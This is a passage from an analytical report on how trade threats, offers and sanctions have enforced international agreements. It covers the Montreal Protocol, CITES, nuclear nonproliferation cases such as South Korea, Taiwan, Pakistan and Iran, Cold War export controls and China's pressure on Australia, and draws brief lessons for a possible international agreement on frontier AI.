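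Another is that substitutes turned out to be cheap. In 1987, American companies had more than $128 billion worth of equipment that relied on CFCs, and industries argued that there were no affordable alternatives. But many firms switched faster and at lower cost than predicted. Texas Instruments saved more than $300,000 a year by redesigning its production so that circuit boards needed less cleaning.

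But the substitutes were partly a result of the treaty. DuPont, the main American producer, announced in 1986 that alternatives could be on sale in volume within five years, given appropriate incentives. Dugoua (2021), in *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements*, found that the Protocol's restrictions substantially increased research and innovation on alternatives. The trade ban probably helped, because a company that developed a substitute could expect the market for the old chemicals to shrink nearly everywhere.

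Cheap substitutes and the trade ban also reinforced each other. Substitutes reduced the gain from free riding, so the ban could persuade a country to join even when fewer others had. The Montreal Protocol is therefore weak evidence that a trade threat can make countries give up something they value highly and cannot replace, which may be true of frontier AI.

The Montreal Protocol survived its ten-year grace period for developing countries, and every country has now ratified it. *Who will win the ozone game?* had used game theory to argue that the grace period made the agreement unstable. Consumption in developing countries did grow at first, rising by 95% in China and 193% in India between 1986 and 1994, while it fell by 88% in the European Union and 85% in Japan.

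### Compliance after joining

The trade ban applied mainly to countries outside the treaty. The drafters chose a cooperative procedure for members that missed their targets, because they feared that countries would become defensive if they felt on trial. A member can report itself to a committee of ten member states, which gathers information and recommends a remedy to the full meeting of members. The full meeting can arrange help, issue a caution or, arguably, suspend a member.

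In 1997, Russia, Latvia and Lithuania were out of compliance and had reported themselves. Governments meeting that year mainly responded by recommending that the three receive financial help with the phase-out. Russia had also restricted its exports of the chemicals to developing-country members and a group of former Soviet republics. At the same meeting, governments agreed that a member still producing a chemical after its deadline could no longer export used or recycled stocks of it. They rejected a ban on trade with members that failed to license their imports and exports.

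This approach left room for cheating. In the mid-1990s, smugglers moved an estimated 20,000 tons of CFCs a year, often by labelling new CFCs as recycled. In 2019, scientists reported that emissions of one CFC from China had been rising. They could detect this because the chemical collects in the atmosphere, where anyone with the right instruments can measure it.

Lundberg, Szmurlo and Abman (2022), in *Strengthening International Environmental Agreements through Trade Policy*, tested whether a stronger link to trade improved compliance with the Montreal Protocol. Some regional trade agreements require their members to comply with the Protocol or to control the same chemicals. Lundberg and colleagues compared countries' consumption of the chemicals with their Protocol targets in the three years before and after they signed each trade agreement. CFC consumption fell significantly further relative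 to the target when the agreement contained such a clause. The effect was smaller for halons, which are used in fire extinguishers, and they found no significant effect for two of the other three groups of chemicals.

However, the average country in the sample was already about 1,400 tons below its CFC target. The clauses may therefore have made compliant countries cut further without stopping many violations. The study also assumes that governments did not time their trade agreements to match changes in their environmental policy.

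The results on joining are less certain. In the model that compares each country with itself over time, each additional trade agreement with such a clause raised a country's rate of ratifying amendments by about 20% to 180%, depending on the amendment. In the simpler model, the effect was also positive but not statistically significant for any amendment. The first model may exaggerate the effect, because a country leaves the data once it ratifies, and the number of its trade agreements is usually highest by then.

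### Suspending trade with members that break the rules

The Convention on International Trade in Endangered Species (CITES), which entered into force in 1975 and has 185 parties, uses trade penalties against its own members. It bans commercial trade in species threatened with extinction and controls trade in others that could become threatened (Congressional Research Service, 2026). Members must submit annual trade reports and pass laws to enforce these rules.

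The treaty's original text did not provide for trade suspensions. Members developed them through a series of resolutions and summarised the procedure in guidelines in 2007. The process should begin with support. A committee of members can ask a country for special reports or a plan to correct the problem, and as a last resort it recommends that all members suspend trade with that country in some or all listed species. Reasons include missing reports, inadequate laws and exports that threaten a species. When exports are the problem, a companion OECD study describes a scientific committee that reviews heavily traded animals and may recommend export quotas or field studies before other members restrict trade.

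In *Enforcing CITES*, Sand (2013) counted at least 43 countries that had faced trade suspensions since 1985. Voigt, a law professor, and Scanlon, a former head of the CITES secretariat, wrote in 2023 that 31 recommendations to suspend trade were in place. They believe the procedure made countries comply much faster than they otherwise would have, though nearly half of the members still lacked laws that fully met the convention's requirements.

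These counts do not show how often countries returned to compliance, because one country can face several suspensions, and 31 open cases could mean either that the penalty often fails or that the committee had recently opened many. The threat of suspension has not been enough to make every government even pass the required laws. Either the trade at stake was too small to matter or the government lacked the staff to fix the problem, which a suspension does not provide.

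Fairness is another problem, since all 31 recommendations were against developing countries. Scanlon has since warned that the committee increasingly skips the supportive steps and moves quickly to suspensions, and that the convention does not oblige members to carry out those suspensions. The advocacy group Rise for Animals reports that a proposal to suspend Cambodia's monkey exports failed largely because countries that buy the monkeys opposed it. If that account is right, the threat of suspension was weakest when the countries making it wanted the goods.

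The treaty against oil pollution from ships made a threat that was easy to believe, because turning a tanker away protected a coastal state's own coast. Barrett and Dannenberg note that coastal states wanted to keep tankers that did not meet the new standard out of their ports.

### Why the climate agreements have no such clause

No climate agreement so far has linked emissions to trade. Under the Kyoto Protocol, a country that missed its target had to make up the shortfall in the next period, plus another 30%, but it could avoid this penalty by leaving, as Canada did. The Paris Agreement lets each country set its own target. Its compliance committee must act non-punitively, and the strongest step it can take is to publish findings about a country that has not submitted required information.

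Part of the reason is that the Montreal Protocol covered a small group of chemicals that customs officers could stop at the border, while greenhouse gases come from producing almost everything. A similar ban would cover most world trade, or officials would have to work out the emissions from making each product. That calculation is close to the task that the Montreal technical panel judged impractical for CFCs.

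Cutting emissions also costs much more than replacing CFCs, so a penalty would have to be larger to work. The countries most likely to face trade penalties also took part in the negotiations. Barrett and Dannenberg report that an early draft of the Paris Agreement included options ranging from saying nothing about unilateral trade measures to allowing them at the members' request, and the final text has no link to trade. It was unclear whether the World Trade Organization would accept such penalties, though its past rulings suggest it would view measures more favorably if many countries had agreed on them.

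Nearly every country joined the Paris Agreement, but the agreement could not stop the United States from leaving. The withdrawal took effect on January 27, 2026, according to *How the Montreal Protocol Saved the World*, and the agreement gives the remaining members no trade penalty to use in response.

### Offering trade to military allies

Military alliances are useful evidence because governments often used trade as a reward for joining them. Paul Poast's *Does Issue Linkage Work?* (2012) examined negotiations over European alliances between 1860 and 1945, including those that failed. The failures matter because signed treaties alone cannot show whether an offer made signing more likely. Poast found that governments were substantially more likely to reach agreement when one of them offered trade concessions.

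Poast's second study, *Can Issue Linkage Improve Treaty Credibility?* (2013), looked at whether alliances held for buffer states, which lie between two rivals. He regarded them as a hard case because an ally may be tempted to abandon a small country in such a dangerous position. Buffer states whose alliances included trade provisions avoided invasion and occupation more often than those whose alliances did not.

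In *Trading for Security* (2006), Andrew Long and Brett Ashley Leeds found that European allies before the Second World War traded more with each other than countries without an alliance did, but only if their alliance treaty also contained economic provisions. This shows that governments followed through on the economic part of the bargain, but it is not direct evidence that they kept their military promises.

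All three results could partly reflect how much governments valued the alliance. A government that badly needed an ally would be more willing both to offer that ally trade and to defend it. Governments also made these offers to countries they wanted as partners, so the results are weak evidence about whether a rival would accept limits on its weapons in exchange for trade.

### What offers and threats achieved

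Offers seem to have worked better than trade threats at bringing in countries that had little interest in a treaty. Before the Fund existed, India and China could refuse the Montreal Protocol and supply their own large markets. The trade threats available to the other members could not change that, but a fairly small amount of money did. South Korea, which depended on exports, joined even though it expected the money to fall short of its costs. Threats are therefore most useful against countries that sell a lot to members, while offers are more useful for countries that can manage without that trade.

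Market access offered as a reward can also become a threat, because once an ally has built industries around that access, its partner can threaten to take it away. Trade agreements that give access in return for environmental promises work the same way. Lee's *Organizing for Issue Linkage* cites Bastiaens and Postnikov's finding that American trade agreements led partner countries to strengthen their environmental standards more quickly because the United States was committed to strict, punitive enforcement. The EU's agreements include many more promises on subjects outside trade, but Conconi cites a comparison of 14 American and 14 European agreements in which many of the European promises had no legal force.

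Enforcement also depends on someone noticing violations. Lee studied the positions of 32 environmental groups on American trade agreements from 2002 to 2023. Groups with close ties to international organizations, which could supply information about violations and help press for action, were more likely to support linking trade to environmental rules. Others, including the Sierra Club, doubted that the government would enforce the rules.

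Rewards can also harm outsiders. Conconi describes a model by Limão in which a large country lowers its tariffs for a small one in exchange for cooperation on another issue. The large country then has a reason to raise tariffs on everyone else, because that makes its offer to the small country more valuable.

### Do the lasting agreements share a design?

The Montreal Protocol and CITES, among the longest-lasting agreements with trade penalties, share several features. Members know in advance what will trigger a penalty, although CITES worked this out only after it was in force. A country can end a penalty by meeting a stated condition, such as ratifying the treaty or passing a law. Both agreements also offer help to countries that cannot afford to comply, though the Montreal Protocol offers far more.

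These features do not guarantee success. The pesticide methyl bromide falls under the same Protocol, with the same Fund and a similar ban on trade with non-members. In 1997, it was the most important ozone-depleting chemical without a phase-out date that applied to every member. The technical panel saw no significant obstacle to stricter controls, but governments disagreed strongly. They moved the deadline for rich countries from 2010 to 2005 and allowed exemptions for "critical uses". After 2005, the United States received the largest exemptions, and its farmers kept using the chemical on crops such as strawberries for about another decade.

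The trade ban could not prevent this because it penalised countries that stayed outside the agreement, and the United States had joined it and helped write its rules. An AI agreement could have the same problem if the countries with the most advanced developers could approve their own exemptions.

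## What happened when economic threats were used to stop nuclear programmes and technology exports?

Nuclear programmes are a harder test of economic threats than CFCs. Most countries could give up CFCs cheaply once manufacturers had developed substitutes, but a government that fears invasion may see no substitute for a nuclear weapon. Cold War export controls test whether a government can use threats to stop its allies from trading with a rival.

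### Countries that never started

The United States had no consistent policy of punishing countries that sought the bomb until India's first nuclear test in 1974. Over the next few years, Congress passed laws that required the government to cut off aid to countries that took certain steps towards a weapon.

Nicholas Miller's *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) finds that since the late 1970s, sanctions have not stopped nuclear programmes that were already under way, but the threat of sanctions has deterred countries that depend on the United States from starting one. It uses data on countries around the world from 1950 to 2000, Miller's own list of American sanctions over nuclear programmes, and case studies of South Korea and Taiwan. Nearly a dozen countries started programmes between 1960 and 1980. After 1980, only Iran and Iraq did, and neither depended much on the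 United States, according to Brown University's profile *Nicholas Miller*.

Miller later expanded the argument into a book, *Stopping the Bomb*, which Saunders, Coe and colleagues (2019) discuss in *ISSF Roundtable XI-9*. In it, Miller counts 22 cases in which the United States imposed sanctions on a programme already under way, and the sanctions succeeded in only three. That fits Drezner's argument that most successful coercion ends at the threat stage. Matthew Fuhrmann, one of the reviewers, notes that a government that starts a nuclear programme despite a credible threat has usually decided it can bear the sanctions.

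Miller expects imposed sanctions to work in two situations. The government may not have expected sanctions when it started its programme, as in South Korea and Taiwan, which began theirs before the American laws were passed. Or the sanctions may cost more than it expected, for example because many countries joined in.

A country may never have started a nuclear programme because it didn't want one, or because American troops on its soil made it feel safe. Miller counts those troops as a form of dependence on the United States, along with trade and aid. To address these other explanations, he compares the periods before and after 1976. If dependence discouraged programmes only because it came with protection, it should have done so in both periods. He finds that dependence reduced the chance of a programme after 1976, whether or not he accounts for membership of the Non-Proliferation Treaty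 (NPT), in which most countries promise not to acquire nuclear weapons.

But other things changed at about the same time. The NPT took effect in 1970, and the main exporters of nuclear technology began to coordinate their controls in the mid-1970s. Fuhrmann points out that the years after 1970 and the years after 1976 overlap so much that a statistical model can hardly separate the effect of the treaty from that of the American laws. There is fairly good evidence that threats deterred some dependent countries, but it doesn't show how many.

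### South Korea and Taiwan

President Park Chung Hee of South Korea became interested in nuclear weapons when the Nixon administration planned to withdraw American troops (Han, 2020, *South Korea and Nuclear Weapons*). In July 1974, the US embassy in Seoul reported a "visceral feeling" that senior defence planners wanted to be able to build a bomb eventually, according to a declassified telegram published by the National Security Archive (2017). American intelligence estimated that South Korea could have a weapon by 1980 (The Diplomat, 2023, *South Korea's First Attempt at Going Nuclear*). South Korea was negotiating to buy a reactor from Canada and a reprocessing plant from France. A reprocessing plant separates plutonium, which can fuel a bomb, from used reactor fuel.

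The United States pressed the sellers as well as South Korea, the buyer. Canada agreed to attach conditions to its reactor contract. American officials warned Park that buying the French plant would endanger both the financing for a nuclear power station and the wider alliance. South Korea dropped the plant in January 1976, and the United States then promised technical cooperation on nuclear energy, according to Geopolitical Monitor's *The Secret History of South Korea's Nuclear Weapons Program*. In December 1976, Park suspended the whole weapons programme.

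But South Korea continued some of the work in secret. The Nautilus Institute's *Park Chung Hee, the CIA, and the Bomb* attributes this partly to an American plan to withdraw an infantry division and the nuclear weapons stationed with it. The United States was threatening to reduce its protection if South Korea sought a bomb, but it was also reducing that protection for other reasons, which gave Park more reason to want one. South Korea did not close its weapon and missile institutes until 1982. In 2004, it admitted that its scientists had separated a small amount of plutonium in 1982 and enriched a tiny amount of uranium in 2000.

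Taiwan's compliance was even less reliable. According to the Taipei Times (1999), the CIA concluded in 1974 that Taiwan was running its programme "with a weapon option clearly in mind" and could build a device in about five years. After international inspectors found signs of work on plutonium and enriched uranium, Premier Chiang Ching-kuo promised in September 1976 that Taiwan would not build reprocessing facilities. The next year, inspectors detected suspicious attempts to use spent fuel from a research reactor, according to The Diplomat (2016).

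By April 1977, Taiwan had closed a laboratory and stopped a heavy-water reactor project that worried Washington, but a later American visit found signs of a secret uranium enrichment programme. The historian William Burr, writing for the Carnegie Endowment (2007), describes pressure so intense that Chiang complained that the United States was treating Taiwan "in a fashion which few other countries would tolerate". But Taiwan still needed American arms and protection, and Washington was about to move its official recognition to Beijing. Chiang declared that his government had no intention of developing nuclear weapons.

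That was the third secret confrontation in three years, according to the National Security Archive's *U.S. Opposed Taiwanese Bomb during 1970s*. Another followed in 1988, after a senior Taiwanese nuclear scientist who had been informing the CIA left for the United States. Washington then made Taiwan shut down the research reactor.

Both governments gave in because they depended on the United States for their survival, a much stronger dependence than trade creates. Neither stopped wanting the option of a bomb, so the United States had to keep watching them, renewing its threats and honouring its side of the bargain. In *The End of Inhibition*, Anderson, Bell and Tretter (2023) interpret a 2023 agreement with South Korea as a sign that the United States now has to offer more in return. The United States promised closer consultation on nuclear planning and more visible deployments of its forces,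 and South Korea reaffirmed that it would not build nuclear weapons.

### Pakistan

The United States cut aid to Pakistan in the late 1970s because of its nuclear programme. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, the United States needed Pakistan's help to supply the Afghan resistance. In 1981, the Reagan administration agreed to a six-year, $3.2 billion aid package, and Congress waived the penalties.

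In 1985, Congress tried to restore the threat by requiring the president to certify every year that Pakistan did not possess a nuclear device. Presidents Reagan and Bush certified this until 1990, when Bush refused and aid stopped. Soviet troops had left Afghanistan the year before. By the time aid stopped, Pakistan could build a bomb, and it tested several in 1998.

Pakistan received a lot of American aid, so the threat would look strong if we counted only Pakistan's dependence. But the United States also needed Pakistan's help with the war in Afghanistan, and Pakistan's leaders could see that Washington would not risk the war over the nuclear issue. A threat that links two issues can therefore fail because the threatener needs the target's help on a third. This could easily happen with AI, since the United States and China also need each other's cooperation on trade, military crises and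 other issues.

Miller argues that rewards work less well than sanctions, partly because American offers did not stop France or Pakistan. The political scientist Andrew Coe disagrees, arguing that both countries expected to receive the benefits whether or not they gave up their programmes, so the offers gave them no reason to stop.

### Iran and the promise of relief

In 2015 Iran agreed with the United States, five other powers and the European Union to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. It would enrich uranium to no more than 3.67%, far below weapons grade, keep no more than 300 kilograms of enriched uranium, and admit inspectors. American sanctions alone had achieved little since the 1980s. Iran made these concessions only after Europe and the United Nations had also imposed severe sanctions, which fits Miller's point about costs that a government did not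 expect.

President Trump withdrew from the agreement in May 2018 and restored American sanctions, although the evidence showed that Iran was complying. His administration objected that some limits would expire and that the agreement did not cover missiles or Iran's support for armed groups. Iran kept to the limits for about another year and then began to exceed them in steps. By 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60%.

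Miller gives other examples of unreliable relief in a commentary for the think tank CNAS, *The Eroding Value of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2019). Iraq dismantled its weapons programmes after the 1991 Gulf War but remained under heavy sanctions, and the United States invaded in 2003. Under a 1994 agreement, North Korea froze its plutonium programme for eight years, while the United States repeatedly delayed the benefits it had promised. North Korea also started a secret enrichment programme, and the agreement collapsed. Libya gave up its programme in 2003, and eight years later a NATO air campaign helped overthrow its leader.

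Miller suggests that presidents consult Congress more closely, so that the next administration is less likely to abandon a deal. He also suggests that the United States make sanctions relief more reliable by delivering it quickly, and that it settle the nuclear issue before other disputes, even if this means lifting some sanctions imposed for other reasons. Lifting those sanctions would make relief more valuable, but the United States would lose leverage on the other disputes.

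Iran also had better alternatives to the agreement by the time the United States tried to restore it. Anderson and colleagues report that Iran sold more oil to China in 2022 than in 2017, when American sanctions did not apply to those sales. They also cite Colin Kahl, who helped negotiate the 2015 agreement and argued in 2018 that the United States could not get a better deal with less leverage.

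Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 and went to war with Iran in February 2026. In June 2026, Washington and Tehran signed a memorandum that again tied sanctions relief to nuclear limits. American officials said relief would increase as Iran cooperated (Iran Herald, *US-Iran peace talks*), and the United States waived its oil sanctions for 60 days (Gulf Times, *After first talks US waives oil sanctions against Iran*, 2026). But the two sides disagreed about who should act first. The head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear inspectorate, said his inspectors would visit the enrichment sites, while Iran said the visits would happen only after a final deal (AP, *UN nuclear boss says inspectors will visit Iran sites*, 2026).

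On November 16, Iran said it would keep inspectors out of the bombed sites until the war had ended permanently and the other side had met its conditions. Three days later, the United States, Britain, France and Germany demanded that Iran restore access (Israel National News, *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections*, 2026).

This deadlock persists partly because Iran fears another attack and says that inspectors might help the United States assess the damage from its bombs. Broken promises also contribute, since the US withdrawal from the nuclear deal in 2018 made it harder for Iran to accept limits first and wait for sanctions relief later. The order of steps would matter less if both sides could reverse them quickly, but while the United States can restore sanctions within days, Iran cannot easily recover uranium it has shipped abroad or equipment it has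 destroyed.

### Nuclear hedging

Nuclear hedging means stopping short of a weapon but keeping the ability to build one. A country may do this to avoid sanctions, to be ready if an ally abandons it, or to have something to bargain with. Taiwan's programme in the 1970s is an example, and Iran's, with its stockpile of uranium enriched to 60%, is a more advanced one.

A country can hedge without breaking a rule against weapons by enriching uranium close to weapons grade. Only one kind of uranium atom, U-235, is useful for a bomb, and natural uranium has about 138 other atoms for each one. Enrichment removes these other atoms. Reactor fuel enriched to 5% has 19 for each U-235 atom. Uranium enriched to 60% has two for every three U-235 atoms, and weapons-grade uranium, at 90%, has one for every nine. A country that has reached 60% has therefore removed nearly all the atoms it needs to remove for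 a bomb.

Before the 2025 strikes, Iran had an estimated 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%. Stephen N R reports in *Has Iran moved closer to a nuclear bomb* that this could be enough for as many as ten bombs if Iran enriched it further and made it into weapons. Inspectors have no verified evidence that Iran has moved towards a bomb, but they have not been able to check the stockpile since the strikes and cannot say where all of it is or whether Iran has enriched it further.

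The NPT lets members enrich uranium for peaceful purposes under inspection, so a country can agree not to build a bomb and still move closer to being able to make one. American officials went further with South Korea and Taiwan, demanding that both give up reprocessing, because a plant would have shortened the time needed to make a bomb whatever its owner intended. Giving up a facility is a bigger demand, but outsiders can check it more easily than a promise about intentions. An AI agreement would involve a similar choice between banning certain dangerous systems and limiting the computing power available to train them.

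### Cutting off aid to allies

The United States, its NATO allies and Japan used the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) to agree on lists of goods they would not sell to the Soviet Union and its allies. Bown (2023) writes that members founded it in 1949, met in secret and had to agree unanimously, which was easy at first because Europe and Japan depended on American aid. CoCom had no founding treaty. The Jamestown Foundation describes it as a gentlemen's understanding in which any member could veto an export, and the United States used its veto most often.

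Congress added a threat in 1951 with the Mutual Defense Assistance Control Act, known as the Battle Act. If a country that received American aid knowingly let embargoed goods go to the Soviet bloc, the president had to end all military, economic and financial aid to that country. He could make an exception if the goods were not arms or nuclear materials and ending aid would harm American security.

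The first large test came at the end of 1952. Britain, France and Italy had allowed shipments worth $2.5 million that companies had agreed to before the embargo took effect. In a letter published by the Truman Library (1952), President Truman explained that he had to either end all aid to the three countries or excuse the shipments. He continued the aid, and Eisenhower did the same in later cases.

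The threat to end aid was too large to carry out. The United States was giving the aid so that these allies could help defend Europe against the Soviet Union, and ending it over such a small quantity of goods would have helped the Soviet Union far more than the shipments did. The law did not let Truman impose a smaller penalty, such as withholding aid equal to the value of the shipments. The threat may still have made allies more careful, but its effect is hard to separate from that of their own fear of the Soviet Union, which was strongest in those years.

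The allies became less willing to restrict trade as their economies recovered. During the Korean War, CoCom members restricted trade with China more severely than trade with the Soviet Union. ChinaTalk discusses this "China differential" in *Cold War Lessons for a Constrained America*. In 1954, members substantially shortened the list of goods restricted for the Soviet Union. In 1957, Britain abandoned the stricter rules on China despite American objections, and most other members soon did the same.

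### The Siberian pipeline

In the early 1980s, Western European companies agreed to supply pipe, turbines and compressors for a pipeline that would carry Siberian gas to Western Europe. Their governments wanted the gas and the jobs. The Reagan administration feared that Europe would become dependent on Soviet energy and that gas sales would pay for Soviet weapons.

After Poland's communist government declared martial law in December 1981, Reagan stopped American companies from selling oil and gas equipment to the Soviet Union. In June 1982, he extended the ban to foreign subsidiaries of American companies and foreign companies making equipment under American licences. The ban now covered goods made in Europe under contracts that European governments had approved.

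Britain, France, West Germany and Italy told their companies to honour the contracts. France ordered the French subsidiary of the American company Dresser to deliver its compressors, and the United States cut that subsidiary off from American goods. It punished other European suppliers too. The United States was still selling grain to the Soviet Union, so European leaders could say that Washington was asking them to give up more trade than American farmers had to.

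Reagan lifted the sanctions in November 1982. He said the allies had agreed to review their trade with the Soviet Union together, but France denied accepting any such bargain. The Soviet Union completed the pipeline.

The sanctions hurt companies that needed American parts and may have delayed the work. They failed as coercion because European governments thought the United States had no right to tell companies in Europe what to sell. *CoCom and American Export Control Policy* (Mastanduno, 1990) describes trade with the Soviet bloc as one of the most divisive issues in the alliance. Giving in would also have exposed the allies to similar demands later, and they had a good chance of winning because the United States needed their cooperation on other issues, including the deployment of new nuclear missiles in Europe the following year.

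### Toshiba and Kongsberg

Between 1982 and 1984, the Japanese company Toshiba Machine sold the Soviet Union large computer-controlled milling machines that could shape submarine propellers. A subsidiary of the Norwegian state arms company Kongsberg supplied the controllers. CoCom rules banned the sale, and the companies obtained export licences by falsely describing the equipment. The sale became a public scandal in 1987, after a former employee of a Japanese trading company reported it to CoCom.

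American officials said that the machines had helped the Soviet Union build quieter submarines, which are harder to track. How much they helped is disputed, because some Soviet submarines had become quieter before the machines were in use. Members of Congress smashed a Toshiba radio outside the Capitol, and the Senate voted to ban imports of all Toshiba products.

American companies that relied on Toshiba's components lobbied against a full ban, and the final law, passed in 1988, was much narrower. For three years, it banned imports from Toshiba Machine and the Kongsberg subsidiary and barred US government agencies from buying from the parent companies.

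By then, Japan had raised the maximum prison sentence for illegal exports of this kind from three to five years and hired more export inspectors. Norway also tightened its controls, and Kongsberg closed the subsidiary. Most of these changes came before the American penalties took effect, so the threat and the embarrassment probably mattered more than the penalties.

The United States succeeded here after failing over the pipeline partly because it demanded less. Japan and Norway had already accepted the rule, and their own companies had deceived them. Japan could punish Toshiba Machine without conceding that Washington had the right to set Japanese trade policy. Toshiba also earned far more in the American market than it could from sales to the Soviet Union.

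CoCom's wider problems persisted despite tighter enforcement. Mastanduno (2025) concludes that the control lists grew over time, which weakened enforcement and encouraged members to defect, and that the Soviet Union still obtained key technologies. Members dissolved CoCom in 1994, after the Soviet Union collapsed. The Wassenaar Arrangement, which replaced it in 1996, gives no member a veto over another's exports.

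### What separates the successes from the failures?

The table compares the threats. The United States could keep its word by carrying out a threat or by delivering promised benefits.

| Case | Dependence on the United States | Agreement about the danger | Demand | Did the United States keep its word? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea, 1975–76 | Very high | Low | Give up a planned plant | Mostly, but it also planned to withdraw troops | Complied, with some secret work |
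| Taiwan, 1976–88 | Very high | Low | Give up reprocessing and enrichment | Partly: arms sales continued, official ties ended | Complied under repeated pressure |
| Pakistan, 1977–90 | High, but mutual | Low | Stop the programme | No, it waived penalties | Built the bomb |
| Iran, 2015–18 | Low, but exposed to wider sanctions | Low | Accept limits | No, it withdrew relief | Complied, then expanded |
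| Battle Act, 1952 | High | Fairly high | Stop listed exports | No, it excused breaches | Mostly complied |
| Pipeline, 1982 | Moderate | Low | Break approved contracts | It imposed sanctions, then withdrew them | Refused |
| Toshiba-Kongsberg, 1987 | High for Toshiba | Fairly high | Enforce an existing rule | Yes, with a reduced penalty | Tightened controls |

The target's dependence on the threatener mattered in the clearest successes, but Pakistan shows that dependence is not enough if the threatener needs something else more urgently. The target must also be unable to get what it depends on elsewhere. Anderson and colleagues note that in 2014 the United States had to accept a non-binding statement from Vietnam that it would not enrich uranium, because Japan and Russia were willing to sell reactors with fewer conditions. Of the 33 foreign-built power reactors on which construction has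 begun since 2000, the United States has supplied four, while Russia and China have supplied 19.

South Korea and Taiwan gave in while still fearing for their security, so a shared view of the danger was not essential for a small number of very dependent allies. It mattered more in CoCom, where many governments had to restrict their own companies every day and the United States could not watch every shipment. Agreement about the danger also allowed the Toshiba dispute to end in better enforcement.

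Most of the demands that worked were limited or came early. South Korea gave up a plant that France had not yet built, whereas a country that already has a nuclear weapon would have to give up something it may see as its best protection. This is a reason to make demands about AI systems before governments come to rely on them, though governments will also have less evidence of the danger then.

These comparisons can suggest explanations but cannot confirm them. The table has only seven cases, only three of Miller's 22 sanctions episodes succeeded, and several conditions usually changed together. South Korea and Taiwan, for example, were both small, threatened by a neighbour, dependent on American protection, and still years from a bomb. Much of the record also comes from American archives. Julia Macdonald, another reviewer of Miller's book, points out that Taiwan may have believed the American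 threats but thought it could hide its work or that Washington would abandon it anyway.

The United States was also the main threatener in every case, and its economy was far larger than any target's, so no case shows what happens when two powers of similar size threaten each other. Coe argues that the United States could not have stopped the spread of nuclear weapons without Soviet cooperation, because if either superpower had helped its allies get the bomb, the other would have done the same, leaving both worse off than if neither had. If he is right, the success of American pressure on allies depended on an understanding with the Soviet Union that economic threats had not created.

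## How do threatened countries hedge and retaliate?

South Korea and Taiwan gave in to American pressure over nuclear weapons partly because no other country could protect them. Most countries that face an economic threat have more options. They can find other suppliers and customers, make at home what they used to import, or team up with countries in the same position. Each of these reduces what they would lose by refusing, and therefore what the threatener can demand. Every threat also gives its target, and other countries watching, a reason to take these steps.

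The economist Albert Hirschman argued in 1945 that countries become dependent when a few large partners dominate their trade. In 2019, the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman applied this idea to networks. A government that controls a central hub, such as the main system for international payments, can cut other countries off from everyone who uses the hub.

### How threats wear out leverage

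Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*, model this in three stages. Governments first set taxes and subsidies that steer what their own firms buy. One dominant country then demands concessions from foreign firms and threatens to cut off any that refuse. Finally, the firms accept or refuse, and produce with the inputs they still have.

Let V be what a firm earns with access to the dominant country's inputs, V° what it earns without them, and C the cost of the concession. The firm accepts if

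V − C ≥ V°

The dominant country can therefore get a concession of at most V − V°. If a firm earns 10 with access and 6 without it, the maximum is 4.

In the basic model, the firm earns 10 with access and 6 without it. The dominant country demands the full difference of 4, so the firm ends up with 6 whether it accepts or refuses. The firm's government gains nothing from the access and can help the firm only by raising what it earns without access. If the government subsidises a home alternative that lets the firm earn 7 after a cut-off, the dominant country can demand only 3.

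Economies of scale strengthen this incentive. A home payment system works better when more local banks use it, so each bank that relies on the foreign system makes the home one a worse fallback. In the basic model, each government does best by barring its firms from the foreign system entirely. The dominant country then loses its leverage, and everyone is worse off than if that country had been unable to make threats. Each departure also makes the shared system less useful to the countries still in it, which gives them more reason to leave.

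A dominant country may therefore gain by limiting its own threats. Suppose it could credibly promise never to take more than 1 of the firm's 10. The firm would keep 9, more than the 7 it could earn alone, so its government would have less reason to leave, and the dominant country would collect 1 instead of nothing. Clayton and colleagues prove that, in their basic model, a small enough limit of this kind is always better than no limit. They suggest that organizations like the World Trade Organization help a powerful country keep its leverage by restricting how the country uses it.

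The more general version of the model predicts only a tendency towards complete separation. The model also leaves out how long it takes to build an alternative, and it allows only one country to make threats, so its targets cannot retaliate.

### Why a small alternative can be enough

The model also shows why a target need not replace most of its trade. If the dominant country controls a share ω of the foreign supply of something and withdraws it, the average price of the foreign supply rises by a factor of

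(1/(1 − ω))^(1/(σ − 1))

where σ measures how easily buyers can switch between suppliers. Clayton and colleagues use 1.78 for financial services, which are hard to replace, and 6 for everything else. The table applies their formula to several levels of control.

| Share that the dominant country controls | Price multiplier, financial services | Price multiplier, other goods and services |
|---|---|---|
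| 50% | 2.4 | 1.15 |
| 80% | 7.9 | 1.38 |
| 90% | 19 | 1.58 |
| 95% | 47 | 1.82 |

A cut-off raises the price of financial services about 19-fold if the coercing country provides 90% of the foreign supply, but only about 8-fold if it provides 80%. A new supplier with a tenth of the market can therefore remove much of a threat's force. Threats over ordinary trade are fairly weak to begin with, because losing 90% of the foreign supply of ordinary goods raises their price by only about 60%.

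By this measure, American leverage depends heavily on finance, where the United States and its allies often control more than 80% of a country's foreign supply. Chinese leverage comes almost entirely from goods. Clayton and colleagues note that these broad categories may hide China's control of particular inputs such as rare earths, metals used in strong magnets.

### Australia's redirected exports

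In April 2020, Australia called for an independent inquiry into the origins of COVID-19. Over the next year, China put tariffs of about 80% on Australian barley and up to 218% on wine, and blocked or delayed shipments of coal, cotton, timber and lobster. Its embassy gave journalists a list of 14 complaints, including Australia's decision to keep the Chinese company Huawei out of its 5G network.

Australia's treasurer, Josh Frydenberg, reported in September 2021 that exports of the affected goods to China had fallen by A$5.4 billion over the year to the June quarter. Sales of the same goods to other countries had risen by A$4.4 billion, offsetting about four fifths of the loss, though rising coal prices probably inflated that figure. Sales elsewhere rose partly because China still needed barley and coal. When it bought them from other countries, those countries' former customers bought from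 Australia.

Australian wine producers did much worse, because they had built a market for expensive wine in China that no other country could quickly replace. Their sales to mainland China fell by about 97% in 2021, and Australia's total wine exports fell by about 30%. China did not restrict iron ore imports, the most damaging threat available, because Australia supplied more than 60% of them and restrictions would have hurt Chinese steelmakers too.

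China lifted the barley tariffs in 2023 and the wine tariffs in 2024. Australia had suspended its World Trade Organization complaints in return for reviews of the tariffs, but it kept the Huawei ban and joined a new security pact with the United States and Britain in 2021. China therefore got very little from about four years of pressure.

### What retaliation adds

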